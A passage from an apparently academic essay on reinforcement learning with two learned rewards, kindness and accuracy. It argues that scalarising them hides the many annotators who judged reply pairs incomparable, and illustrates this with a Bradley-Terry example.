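The objection is stronger for training. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number, so developers with two learned rewards must still decide how to combine them. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, make the same point about measuring well-being. Any procedure that turns incomplete preferences into a complete ranking must decide how to rank the incomparable cases, which they regard as an unavoidable normative choice.

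Adding the two rewards doesn't avoid that choice. Suppose one reply scores 2 higher than another on kindness and 1 lower on accuracy. With the parameters in the earlier table, 68% of annotators call the pair incomparable, 13% call it equal, 13% prefer the kinder reply and 5% prefer the more accurate one. The differences sum to 1, which under a Bradley-Terry model gives a 73% preference for the kinder reply, but that figure reflects only the 18% of annotators who named a winner.

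Developers who keep the two rewards separate can see that the kinder reply ranks higher only if kindness has more than a third of the weight. They can then choose the weight openly, or let each user set it, while the dataset still records that most annotators ranked neither reply above the other.
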